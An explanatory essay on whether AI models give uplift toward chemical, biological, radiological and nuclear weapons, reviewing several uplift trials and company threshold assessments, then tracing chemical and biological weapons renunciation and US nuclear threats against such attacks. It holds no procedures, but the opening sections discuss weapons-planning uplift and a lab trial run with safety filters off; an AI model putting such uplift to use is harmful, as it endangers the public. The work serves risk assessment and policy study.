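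Amazon ran a much larger trial, reported in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). It recruited 527 people with a little relevant education and gave each a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenario. The nuclear scenario was about smuggling nuclear material. In the other three, a lone attacker with $7,500 wanted to cause at least 100 casualties. Some participants planned with an unreleased AI model, some planned without it, and some planned without it and then used it to revise their plans. Experts scored each plan without knowing whether AI had been used. To count as "material" uplift, a gain had to be statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring scale, both for new plans and for revised ones.

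Only the radiological plans met that standard. Of the four fields, biology showed the least uplift. In chemistry, the model improved the operational side of revised plans but not the science. Yet the experts rated the model's teaching at least as good as a specialist's in 19% of the biological cases and 69% of the chemical ones, so good instruction did not reliably produce a good plan. On average, they gave AI-assisted plans a 7% chance of delivering the weapon for biology, 11% for chemistry and 23% for radiological material. Amazon then added safeguards and retested the model, which no longer exceeded the limits.

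AI seems to help specialists more than non-specialists. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial in which PhD-level biologists planned a catastrophic scenario. They averaged 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone, though graders judged none of the plans fully workable. This may be because specialists can tell good advice from bad.

All these scores are opinions about documents, and a plan that impresses a reader may fail at a step the reader did not consider. No one tried to buy materials, grow anything or evade the police, and a trial that required this would be unethical. The experts' 7% is a guess, since there is hardly any record of such events.

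### Novices in a laboratory

One large trial has tested whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, the non-profit organisation Active Site put 153 people, mostly undergraduates with almost no laboratory experience, in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts for eight weeks. Together, their tasks resembled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but with a harmless virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that half the participants had only the internet, while the others also had the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off. The researchers did not give either group written procedures or tell them which supplies to use, but participants could try each task as often as they liked.

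Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) finished the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The result surprised many people because models were already outscoring specialists on written tests. OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of virologists on questions in their own fields, according to a METR post (2026) by a trial co-author. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the group with AI would finish, compared with 12% of the group without it.

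AI did seem to help people make partial progress. The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. In that group, 69% succeeded in keeping cells alive, compared with 55% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range runs from 0.74, which would mean AI was a hindrance, to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

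So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial of this size would have detected it only about 36% of the time. The result is decent evidence against a huge effect from mid-2025 models, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

A later study of the participants' notebooks and chats attributes much of their failure to the models rather than to their lab skills. The study, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), was a joint analysis by RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. In the DNA assembly task, 60 people with AI requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as requesting the right ones. Only 12 succeeded, which seemed to show how hard the bench work was. But many had requested several items and then used the wrong ones, and just 29 had used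 a combination and a method that could have worked. The success rate among those 29 was 41%, about twice the rate implied by the original count.

The 29 participants may have been more capable anyway, so better advice would not necessarily bring everyone else up to 41%. But choosing the right materials was a problem a computer could help solve, and the models of 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled people in 2025. Repeating the trial with current models could well find more uplift. Until then, the best laboratory evidence is about models that are more than a year out of date.

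The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Active Site supplied the laboratory, the ingredients and legal permission, none of which an attacker would be given, and it split the work into separate tasks that the volunteers never had to combine. On the other hand, the volunteers worked alone for four hours a day and stopped after eight weeks, while a determined group could spend years. The trial also provides almost no evidence about chemical weapons, where the hard parts are closer to industrial engineering than to keeping cells alive.

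### What AI companies report, and viruses that AI designed

Anthropic assesses its models against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons risk. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use known weapons of catastrophic potential. It crosses the second if it can replace the few leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon of this kind. In its September 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic treats the model as having crossed the first threshold, though it says it cannot be certain, and concludes that the model has not crossed the second.

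The evidence for that judgement is mixed. Experts scored the model's help on a scale from 0 (no better than a textbook) to 4 (the insight of a world leader in the field). The biologists' median score was 2. Two chemists thought the help comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, but a third gave it 0. The model was strong on logistics and on summarising research, but it was overoptimistic, made errors of a factor of ten or more, and presented guesses as figures. Users who knew enough to challenge the model caught these mistakes, while others kept them in their work. In a defensive exercise, five biologists worked with AI specialists for 16 hours on protecting a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plant-disease specialists' work from that of the general microbiologists.

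Anthropic has found it harder to judge whether newer models cross the second threshold. When it released Mythos 5 in June 2026, it called the decision "much less clear" than before and said that the model without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In November, the company again concluded that its new model, Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the threshold. Graders estimated that reproducing what expert teams did with Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days without it, up from 8.4 for a slightly older model, but no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agrees with the decision but complains that nobody outside the company can tell what score would have changed it. This is a serious weakness when a company tests its own product.

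Other AI systems design biological molecules instead of answering questions. In September 2025, a group led by Brian Hie of Stanford University reported that Evo, a model trained on genetic sequences, had produced complete designs for viruses that infect bacteria. The researchers tested about 300 designs, and 16 worked. The purpose was medical, since such viruses can kill harmful bacteria. Evo's developers had excluded viruses that infect people from its training data. According to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), Hie says that newer versions can generate proteins that might help fight cancer but could also yield new toxins.

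The experiment proved that AI can design a working virus, but building it still took expert staff and a good laboratory, and about 95% of the designs failed. The virus also infects bacteria, which makes it much simpler than one that infects people. For now, this kind of AI matters mainly to states and skilled teams.

### Where the experts disagree

Most specialists accept that AI helps with planning and research, but they disagree about how much protection the other barriers still give. Janet Egan and Eric Rosenbach of Harvard's Belfer Center warned in 2023, before there was much data, that AI could make biological misuse easier for people without training. RAND's early trial gave little support to that worry, but its later work gives more. In December 2025, two RAND scientists showed that commercial models could help with one of the hardest stages of assembling a virus.

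Olvera argues that the need for facilities, materials and practical skill will continue to stop amateurs. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, likewise told the Hindustan Times that producing a virus takes more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping. SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) disagree. Drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, they argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to harm needs only basic skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard. Active Site's figures partly support both views. With no teacher and no AI, more than half the novices learned to keep cells alive, which many had expected to be difficult, but hardly any completed the whole sequence.

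More than fifty experts discussed the question at a meeting in Washington in June 2025. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) reports their view that chatbots may let more people attempt something dangerous, while specialised design tools may extend what experts can do. They warned against assuming that impressive answers mean real capability, or that today's obstacles will last. One participant pointed out that research guiding policy in 2025 was published in 2024 and tested models built in 2022.

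Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* considered what would follow if a repeat of Active Site's trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. They associated that result with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. They evidently expected the remaining barriers to offset much of the gain, but a doubled risk would still be a very large change.

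## Giving weapons up: no first use and the end of the US biological programme

A government that fears a weapon can respond by limiting or giving up its own. Under a policy of no first use, a state keeps the weapon but says it will use it only against an enemy that has used it first. A state can also destroy its stocks and stop making more, as the United States did with biological weapons after 1969. Complete renunciation reassures rivals, and it may also keep a state from perfecting a cheap weapon and so showing others how to make one.

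### A promise not to go first

After the First World War, many governments wanted to ban gas but doubted they could stop anyone from making it. In 1920, military advisers to the League of Nations concluded that a peacetime ban on production would not prevent use in war, and that banning laboratory research was out of the question. The French delegate René Viviani thought gas production would be even harder to stop than gun production. Lord Robert Cecil, one of the League's architects, suggested asking scientists to publish all their research on war gases, so that no country could gain an advantage from secret research.

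The Geneva Protocol, which governments signed on 17 June 1925, bans only use. It covers gas and, at Poland's suggestion, "bacteriological methods of warfare", but it lets states develop, make and store both. Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, explains that it works like a contract, because parties agreed to be bound only "as between themselves". A party that suffered a gas attack could answer with gas. The Protocol also did not stop a party from using gas against a state that had not joined, a colony or a rebel army. Many governments stated these limits in formal reservations when they ratified, though most have since withdrawn them. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson called the Protocol "in effect, a no-first-use agreement".

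The United States had proposed the ban on gas and then failed to ratify it. The army's Chemical Warfare Service, the American Legion and the American Chemical Society campaigned against it, and opponents argued that enemies would ignore it in wartime and that gas was more humane than bombs and bullets. The Senate did not consent until the 1970s, so in the Second World War American restraint depended on what the president said.

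In June 1942, after reports that Japan was using gas in China, Roosevelt promised "retaliation in kind and in full measure" if it continued (*Statement on Japanese Use of Poison Gas*, 1942). On 8 June 1943 he extended the warning to all the Axis powers and added that Americans would never use such weapons unless their enemies did so first. The threat made using gas riskier for the Axis, and the promise removed one reason to use it, the fear that the Americans were about to. According to *Pressing at the Limits*, the pledge to retaliate protected members of the military coalition against the Axis, but it did not protect the Jews whom Germany was murdering with gas in its camps.

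### Why armies did not use gas in Europe

Britain, France and Germany promised each other at the start of the war to respect the Protocol, and none of them used gas on the battlefields of Europe. The usual explanation is mutual deterrence. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told President Richard Nixon in 1969 that no country had ever started using chemicals against an enemy who also had them. Italy used gas in Ethiopia and Egypt used it in Yemen, and neither had to fear retaliation in kind. Japan did not have to fear it in China either.

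Germany's restraint is harder to explain, because it alone had nerve agents, which are several hundred times as poisonous as the gases of the First World War. Its experts wrongly suspected that the Allies had them too, so deterrence may have worked partly because of that error.

The political scientist Jeffrey Legro gives a different explanation in *Cooperation Under Fire*. He compares gas with two other methods governments had hoped to restrain, submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of cities. A country that used either could also expect its enemy to reply in kind, yet only the restraint on gas lasted. Legro attributes the difference to the beliefs and habits of the armed services. Britain's air force had organised itself around bombing and Germany's navy wanted to sink merchant ships, but neither country's army was keen on gas, which slowed an advance and burdened the troops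 who used it.

British decisions give each explanation some support. In 1940 commanders planned to use gas against German troops landing on English beaches, despite Britain's promise not to use it first. In 1944 Winston Churchill asked his military planners to consider gas attacks on Germany, and they advised against them, partly because Germany would retaliate. Fear of retaliation seems to have persuaded soldiers most when they already saw little to gain from using gas.

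In *The United States and the Geneva Protocol of 1925*, Meselson (1969) thinks that the Protocol also helped, because it put gas and germs in a category of their own. "No gas" is a rule that both sides can understand in the middle of a war. A rule that allowed some gases would invite arguments about which ones were allowed and who had broken it.

### Nixon's review

By 1969 the United States' chemical and biological weapons were both causing political trouble. About 6,000 sheep had died in Utah after the army tested a nerve agent nearby. American forces had spread some 7,000 tons of a powerful tear gas in Vietnam, often to drive enemy soldiers into the open before shelling or bombing them. The new defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for a review of the whole subject, the first in more than fifteen years.

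*U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (Mauroni, 2014) reprints the minutes and memoranda. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, gave Nixon four options for biological weapons. The country could keep both lethal weapons and incapacitating ones, which were meant to make people ill for days; keep only the incapacitating ones; give up its stocks but continue research for attack and defence; or limit itself to defensive research.

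The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep everything. They argued that the weapons helped to deter a germ attack, that they cost little (Wheeler put agents and delivery systems at $7 million a year), and that a closed production plant would take two to three years to reopen. Their representative, Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy, also described how an incapacitating agent could be used to attack an island. The agent would cause a high fever within two to four days, lasting a week or more.

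Every other agency preferred defensive research only. A disease takes days to appear, so a government might not know right away that it was under attack, and a biological reply would be just as slow. Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, thought the two delays might add up to a month. Nobody could predict how far an outbreak would spread. Other countries would regard first use as illegal, and American nuclear weapons already deterred a large biological attack.

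Even the military thought the military case for biological weapons was weak. At the National Security Council on 18 November, Wheeler said that the biological stockpile amounted to "pounds, not tons", and that the chiefs cared less about it than about chemical weapons. Meselson recalls that the programme's developers had great trouble finding a service that wanted to buy the weapons. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* points out that Nixon ended the programme just as it had "reached fruition" after 25 years, though that may describe the science rather than military demand.

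Laird had another reason to give up biological weapons. He complained at the meeting that people who opposed them also opposed chemical weapons, which he considered necessary for deterrence, and he wanted to separate the two. Giving up a biological arsenal that few officers valued might make the chemical arsenal easier to defend to critics.

Nixon announced on 25 November that the United States would renounce all biological warfare, get rid of its stocks and confine its research to defence. It would keep lethal chemical weapons, including those stored in West Germany, for retaliation and extend its policy of no first use to incapacitating chemicals. Nixon also asked the Senate to approve the Geneva Protocol, on the understanding that it did not cover tear gas or herbicides.

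The announcement left out toxins, which are poisons that living things produce and chemists can sometimes make too. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep them. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, Meselson recalls sending Kissinger a paper that quoted a newspaper editorial asking how the president could renounce nerve gas "only to accept botulism". Nixon gave up toxins in February 1970. Kissinger later told Meselson that the only part of the paper that mattered to Nixon was the section on presidential credibility. Meselson was recalling a conversation from long ago, but his account is consistent with the November minutes, in which Nixon and Laird worried a good deal about public relations.

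### The case against a cheap weapon

Meselson had reached his own argument for renunciation in 1963, as a summer consultant to the government's arms control agency. An officer showing him round Fort Detrick, the army's biological laboratory in Maryland, said anthrax would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson thought this was the best possible reason not to develop it, because the United States could afford nuclear weapons and most countries could not. A cheap substitute would add almost nothing to American power while giving many other countries the means to destroy a city.

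Meselson put the argument to Kissinger, a friend from Harvard, and to Congress. *Behind the Nixon Policy for Chemical and Biological Warfare* includes his April 1969 testimony, in which he told senators that it would be "absolutely lunatic" to attack a nuclear power with germs. Germs do not damage missiles, and the victims would have days to launch them. But he thought biological weapons had real advantages for small or poor countries without nuclear weapons. His paper that September estimated that one light aircraft could carry enough germs to kill people over several thousand square miles. He concluded that America's main interest was to keep others from acquiring such weapons, and that a binding promise not to use them would strengthen the expectation that nobody would.

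How much this influenced Nixon is unclear. At a preparatory meeting on 30 October, Kissinger asked whether a country could acquire biological weapons before nuclear ones, and everyone agreed that it could. But the arguments about biological weapons that he listed for Nixon on 17 November did not include the danger of others copying the United States. Low military value and the nuclear deterrent are better documented reasons for Nixon's decision.

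Mauroni finds the nuclear argument insufficient because a president without biological weapons would have to choose between a conventional response and nuclear escalation after a biological attack on American troops. Vannoy also argued in October that if a treaty sharply limited nuclear arms, the United States might face a strong Soviet biological force with nothing to match it. Renunciation thus made deterrence depend more on nuclear threats, which have their own credibility problems.

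### The Soviet violation

Britain had proposed a treaty against biological weapons in July 1969, and Nixon's decision made it much easier for the United States to support one. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in March 1975. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling the weapons, all of which the Geneva Protocol had allowed. Each party also promises never to have them under any circumstances, so one country's cheating does not release the others.

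The Convention has no inspection system. Vannoy had warned that without inspectors on the ground the United States had "zero capability" to tell whether another country was producing germ weapons. Richard Helms, the director of central intelligence, planned to tell the National Security Council that knowledge of Soviet capabilities was very limited. "I hope we know more about ours than about theirs," Nixon said after the briefing. A week later he assured the public that American intelligence would guard against surprise.

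The Soviet Union signed the Convention and secretly expanded its programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian network of institutes. When anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned much more after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Ken Alibek, one of its former managers, later said that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon and had assumed that the Americans were better at hiding their own work.

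Other countries did not reliably follow the American example either. US officials counted four states with offensive programmes when governments signed the Convention and ten by 1989. These were intelligence estimates, and some were disputed. The number might have been higher without the treaty, but when Meselson was asked about this, he called the question very difficult to answer.

He still thinks a treaty without inspections is worth having. A Soviet negotiator once explained to him that a committee usually decides whether to start a secret weapons programme, and that a treaty gives somebody from the foreign ministry a reason to ask what will happen if other countries find out. That objection evidently did not prevail in Moscow. But the treaty did force the Soviet Union to hide its weapons, and it could not openly threaten anyone with weapons it denied having.

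Inspections might have helped, although Meselson warns that a weak system could be worse than none if governments learned from it how easily they could cheat. Negotiators tried for years to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The talks collapsed after the United States withdrew, and Meselson blames the drug industry's trade association, which assumed that its members would object. The head of Merck, a major drug company, later told Meselson that he would have welcomed inspectors. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention does provide for inspections, and under it the United States finished destroying its declared chemical stockpile in 2023.

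The Soviet violation was a serious failure for the treaty, but it did not make Nixon's decision a mistake. The United States gave up weapons that its own forces hardly wanted, and keeping them would probably not have stopped a Soviet programme that American intelligence could barely detect. The violation is much stronger evidence against the hope that other countries would imitate American restraint.

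### What AI changes

Some of the reasoning of 1969 applies just as well to a pathogen designed with AI's help. A country with nuclear weapons still has little use for such a pathogen and an interest in keeping biological weapons difficult and expensive for everyone else. If AI makes biological weapons cheaper, Meselson's argument becomes stronger. The Convention already forbids states to develop them, whatever software they use. Meselson's argument is much weaker for cyber attack, because the major powers use their cyber forces constantly and would lose a great deal by giving them up.

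Government control over the research is the premise that does not hold for AI. In 1969 the government owned the laboratories, paid the scientists and kept the most dangerous results secret, so the president could end the work with an order. Companies in several countries now build the most capable AI models, mainly for customers who have nothing to do with weapons. Advice that helps a novice keep cells alive also helps a medical student. If the United States renounced biological weapons again, chatbots would still give their users the same answers. To change those answers, a government would have to control the models themselves, and it would face the same difficulty Viviani found with gas, which is that the dangerous product comes from an ordinary industry.

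A promise between states also does little to restrain a terrorist group. Aum Shinrikyo started work on germ weapons two decades after the United States stopped. Such a group does not base its decisions on whether its enemies hold back, and it has no diplomatic relations that breaking a treaty could damage.

Defensive work is as hard to separate from offensive work in AI as it was in biological weapons. In 1969 the Joint Chiefs insisted that nobody could develop defences without making some of the weapons to test them against, and Nixon's directive allowed research into "offensive aspects" for that purpose. AI companies face a milder version of this problem in their uplift trials, where people plan attacks with a model's help. Publishing the results helps outsiders judge the danger, but it also draws attention to the possibility of such attacks. Meselson believes that the less people say in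 public about biological weapons, the better.

Statecraft asked Meselson what chemical and biological deterrence could teach people worried about AI. He replied that he had never written about deterrence and that his advice had always been "don't have it in the first place". The developers of Evo, the virus-designing model, did something similar on a small scale when they left viruses that infect people out of its training data. Their decision doesn't bind anyone else, and since the genetic sequences of many such viruses are public, another group could add them to the training data.

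## Nuclear threats against chemical, biological and cyber attack

The United States has given up its own chemical and biological weapons, so it can threaten to answer a chemical or biological attack only with conventional war or nuclear weapons. Since 1991 its leaders have usually declined to say which they would choose. James Baker, secretary of state during the Gulf War, coined the term "calculated ambiguity" for this policy. William Cohen, defence secretary in 1998, said it kept potential attackers "unsure of what our response would be".

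The policy is hard to reconcile with the United States' negative security assurance, an undertaking not to use nuclear weapons against states that lack them. In April 1995 the United States repeated this assurance to the non-nuclear members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which have agreed never to acquire nuclear weapons. The only exception was for a state that attacked in alliance with a nuclear power. The assurance made no exception for chemical or biological attacks, although Iraq, Iran, Libya and North Korea, whose chemical and biological programmes worried Washington most, all belonged to the treaty.

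### The warnings to Iraq

Calculated ambiguity gets its good reputation from the Gulf War, when Iraq had chemical and biological weapons but did not use them. In 1995, officers at Strategic Command cited the war as a reason to keep plans for nuclear retaliation against such weapons. *Why the United States Should Not Use Nuclear Threats* (Sagan, 2000) reexamines what American leaders had threatened and what they had intended.

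President George H. W. Bush and his advisers discussed a possible Iraqi chemical attack at Camp David on 24 December 1990. Bush rejected nuclear retaliation even for such an attack, but they saw no reason to tell Iraq. In his letter to Saddam Hussein of 9 January 1991, Bush warned of "the strongest possible response" without saying whether it could be nuclear. Secretary of State James Baker was more specific with Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz. He said that if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons, the Americans would go beyond freeing Kuwait and remove the regime. Baker later wrote that he had also "deliberately left the impression" that nuclear retaliation was possible.

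Other officials were less careful. General Norman Schwarzkopf, the coalition commander, privately proposed telling Baghdad outright that the United States would respond to a chemical attack with nuclear weapons. Dick Cheney, the defence secretary, suggested in public that Israel might retaliate with unconventional weapons. A Marine general promised "something worse, something terrible" and later admitted that he had made it up. Vice President Dan Quayle instead played down the threat, saying he could not imagine Bush using nuclear weapons, but then added that one never rules options out.

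Several Iraqis later said that the nuclear threat had worked. The former head of military intelligence recalled telling Hussein that the Americans would certainly use nuclear weapons, and officials gave United Nations inspectors a similar account in 1995. Sagan distrusts these statements because by 1995 Iraq wanted sympathy as a victim of nuclear threats, and Hussein could more easily tell his officers that he had spared the nation a holocaust than that he had feared for his own position. In his letter, Bush had also forbidden terrorism and the destruction of Kuwait's oil installations. Iraq ordered terrorist attacks and set fire to the oil fields anyway, so the threat failed on two of its three points.

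The Iraqi records that American forces captured after the 2003 invasion have not settled why Iraq did not use chemical or biological weapons in the 1991 Gulf War. Golov (2013), in *Deterrence in the Gulf War*, used them to study why Iraq fired only conventional missiles at Israel, and concluded that American and Israeli deterrence played a minimal role. The Washington Institute's *Captured Documents* gives deterrence more credit but attributes Iraq's restraint to several factors together. It also rules out technical problems as a full explanation, because the head of Iraq's weapons programmes told Hussein in January 1991 that the chemical and biological weapons were ready. According to *Iraq versus the United States*, a chapter based on the same captured material, Iraqi leaders prepared for a nuclear strike in case they had misjudged what would provoke one. They evidently thought the danger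 was real, but their preparations do not show that it was why they held back.

Hussein also expected to do well without these weapons. He told the American ambassador in July 1990 that American society could not accept 10,000 dead in one battle, and he believed his army could fight the coalition to a standstill. *Escalation and Intrawar Deterrence During Limited Wars in the Middle East* (Terrill, 2009) treats this confidence as an important part of the explanation for his restraint. It says that Hussein feared nuclear escalation but might have been more reckless had he understood how badly he would lose. If so, the 1991 war is weak evidence of how a leader behaves when he knows he is losing.

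The threats may even have made an accident more likely, because an Iraqi missile officer could have mistaken a large conventional explosion for a nuclear one. Hussein had announced in 1990 that his commanders had standing orders to fire chemical weapons at Israel if an atomic bomb struck an Iraqi city while he was out of reach. Inspectors later found evidence consistent with a narrower arrangement, in which a special missile unit held 25 biological and 50 chemical warheads for use if nuclear weapons destroyed Baghdad. On 28 January 1991, American bombs set off an ammunition bunker near Basra, and the explosion was so large that both the Soviet Union and Israel asked Washington whether it had been nuclear. Ten days later, a British commando who saw a huge conventional bomb go off announced over an open radio that the Americans had "just nuked Kuwait".

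### What governments have declared since

During the 1990s American officials found it hard to stay vague about when they might use nuclear weapons. In early 1996 American intelligence reported that Libya was building an underground chemical weapons plant at Tarhunah. William Perry, the defence secretary, promised an "absolutely overwhelming" response to any chemical attack, but in the same testimony he seemed to say that the United States no longer needed conventional weapons to respond. A month later one of his assistants named the nuclear bomb that would be used on the plant. The outcry forced the Pentagon to announce that it was not considering nuclear weapons at all.

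That April the United States also signed protocols promising not to use nuclear weapons against members of an African nuclear-free zone. The White House declared that the promise would not limit its options if a member attacked with weapons of mass destruction. Its lawyers relied on belligerent reprisal, the doctrine that a state may break one agreement in proportionate response to an enemy's breach of another. In December 1997, new targeting guidance required planners to cover non-nuclear states suspected of having chemical or biological weapons. In March 1998 the head of Strategic Command, General Eugene Habiger, told reporters that nuclear weapons "will be used" against rogue states that used weapons of mass destruction. Newspapers printed the threat even though he tried to correct himself.

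Since then, the main statements have appeared in Nuclear Posture Reviews, which most new administrations have produced. The George W. Bush administration kept its 2002 review secret, but the press obtained parts that listed retaliation for chemical and biological attack among the uses of nuclear weapons. That December, the White House publicly reserved the right to respond with "all of our options".

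In 2010, Barack Obama's administration promised not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear NPT members that kept their non-proliferation obligations, even if one of them attacked with chemical or biological weapons. Such a state would face a devastating conventional response instead. But the administration reserved the right to adjust the promise if biological weapons became dangerous enough, citing the rapid pace of biotechnology.

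The first Trump administration kept most of this wording in 2018, as the full text quoted in *A Net Assessment of “No First Use” and “Sole Purpose” Nuclear Policies* (Costlow, 2021) shows. But it now said explicitly that the "extreme circumstances" in which the United States might use nuclear weapons included "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", such as those on civilians, infrastructure, nuclear forces or the systems that control them and warn of attack. It also widened the reservation about biology to cover any technology for such attacks.

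Readers at the time wondered whether the 2018 wording covered cyber attack. In 2013 the Defense Science Board, a panel of Pentagon advisers, had already recommended protecting nuclear forces from hackers so that those forces could deter an existential cyber attack as well as a nuclear one. The 2018 wording is broad enough to include an attack that shuts down a national grid or blinds the early-warning system, whatever the means. An attacker who disables nuclear command systems may be preparing a nuclear strike, so a nuclear threat in reply is at least proportionate to what the victim fears. But a blackout kills slowly and engineers can reverse it, and few opponents would expect a president to kill a city's population in return.

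As a candidate, Joe Biden said he wanted a "sole purpose" policy, under which American nuclear weapons would exist only to deter nuclear attack and, if necessary, to answer it. He kept that as a goal in office, but the Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) concluded that both sole purpose and no first use carried "an unacceptable level of risk", because rivals were developing non-nuclear weapons that could do strategic damage and some allies were especially exposed to them. It described a "very high bar" for nuclear use and a "narrow range" of non-nuclear attacks that might meet it. It repeated the promise to compliant NPT members, this time without reserving the right to adjust it.

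The second Trump administration has not written a public Nuclear Posture Review. In March 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators that he did not plan a formal one and thought the first term's declaratory policy "very good", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won’t Update Nuclear Posture Review* (2026). Two days later he mentioned work on a narrower nuclear strategy. At a conference on 5 August he described it as a "relook at the employment guidance", the president's instructions to the military on planning for nuclear use, and said the public would not see it, according to a recording obtained by Breaking Defense (*Pentagon wants ‘expanding options’ for nuclear weapons, officials say*, 2026). Colby and Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, confirmed that declaratory policy would not change, according to Liang's *DOD Officials Preview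 U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026).

The officials want to change the range of weapons. Colby argued that a president offered only huge strikes might well refuse to order one, and he wants limited options that would not set off an "inexorable spiral". Artur Kacprzyk, a Polish analyst interviewed by Górski in *F-35s and new missiles*, sees this as adding ways to answer a limited nuclear attack, not as a change of doctrine. Defense Daily's *Markey, Merkley press Hegseth on administration’s tactical nuclear plans* reports that two Democratic senators, Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley, asked on 24 November for a classified briefing and for written answers by 15 December. They warned that a president who finds smaller weapons more credible is more likely to use them, in a passage quoted in Common Dreams' *Democratic Senators Urge Hegseth to Dump 'Tactical' Nuclear Weapons Strategy*. The officials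 justified the review by pointing to Russian and Chinese nuclear forces, not to AI-assisted attack.

Other nuclear states have made similar exceptions, some of them wider. India promises not to use nuclear weapons first, but a January 2003 cabinet statement keeps the option of nuclear retaliation for a major biological or chemical attack on India or on Indian forces anywhere. Britain gives non-nuclear NPT members much the same assurance as the United States does, but since 2021 it has reserved the right to review that assurance if chemical or biological weapons, or "emerging technologies that could have a comparable impact", make it necessary. Of all these exceptions, the one for emerging technologies would most easily cover an AI-enabled weapon.

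Russia's November 2024 doctrine has the lowest threshold of the three. It allows a nuclear response to the use of any weapon of mass destruction against Russia, its allies or its forces abroad, and to conventional aggression that critically threatens the sovereignty or territory of Russia or Belarus. It also allows one if enemy action against critical state or military facilities would disrupt Russia's nuclear response. That clause does not specify the means of attack, so a cyber attack could qualify.

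### The commitment trap

Sagan thinks nuclear threats against lesser weapons are dangerous because they can be believable, whereas critics usually object that they are not.

1. A threat deters only if the opponent thinks the president might carry it out.
2. The opponent judges this from five things: the American interests at stake, the danger of counter-retaliation, the president's general reputation, how legitimate a nuclear strike would seem, and what the president would lose by backing down.
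3. Words can do little about the first four, because every leader in a crisis has a reason to exaggerate. They can raise the cost of backing down.
4. The cost that impresses the opponent beforehand also weighs on the president after an attack.
5. Some threats fail.

A nuclear threat that strengthens deterrence also makes a nuclear response more likely if deterrence fails, which Sagan calls the commitment trap.

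Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so his best case is one where they were only threatened, in Cuba. In September 1962 President John F. Kennedy warned vaguely that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles there. When the missiles turned up in October, Kennedy told his advisers that he should have said the month before that "we don't care". But because he had said otherwise, he thought doing nothing would increase the danger. Kennedy then further committed himself to a full retaliatory strike on the Soviet Union if a single nuclear missile was launched from Cuba against any country in the Western Hemisphere.

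The chance of nuclear use is the chance of an attack multiplied by the chance of a nuclear reply to it.

| | Chance of attack | Chance of nuclear reply if attacked | Chance of nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| No nuclear threat | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Threat that halves the chance of attack | 5% | 30% | 1.5% |
| Threat that does not deter | 10% | 30% | 3% |

The threat in the second row deters attacks, making them half as likely, but it triples the chance of nuclear use. Whenever a threat halves the chance of attack but more than doubles the chance of a nuclear reply if an attack occurs, nuclear use becomes more likely.

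The threat could still be worth making. It has cut the risk of a chemical or biological attack by five percentage points and raised the risk of a nuclear strike by one. If the attack would do harm *D* and the nuclear reply would do further harm *N*, the threat is worth making when 0.05*D* is greater than 0.01*N*, that is, when the nuclear reply would be less than five times as bad as the attack. The threat easily fails that test against a nerve-gas attack that kills a few hundred soldiers, but it might pass against a pathogen that could kill millions. However, *N* has to include more than the deaths. Sagan expects that the first nuclear strike since 1945 would persuade other countries to build their own bombs, and during the Gulf War the Indian politician Rajiv Gandhi said for the first time that India should deploy nuclear weapons if the Americans used theirs.

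Sagan argues that American leaders should promise certain and devastating conventional retaliation instead of making nuclear threats and, where appropriate, threaten to overthrow the attacking regime or prosecute its leaders. He admits that this gives up some deterrence and that a president might consider a nuclear response to a biological attack on a city regardless of earlier statements. But he thinks an attacker would fear that response even without an explicit threat.

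The fourth premise is the most doubtful. In 2001 the political scientist Susan Martin replied to Sagan that a president's reputation suffers if he fails to punish, but not because he chooses one means of punishment over another. The Cuban missile crisis fits her view at least as well as Sagan's. Kennedy felt bound to do something, but he ordered a naval quarantine. Bush could have answered an Iraqi gas attack by marching on Baghdad, which was what Baker had actually threatened.

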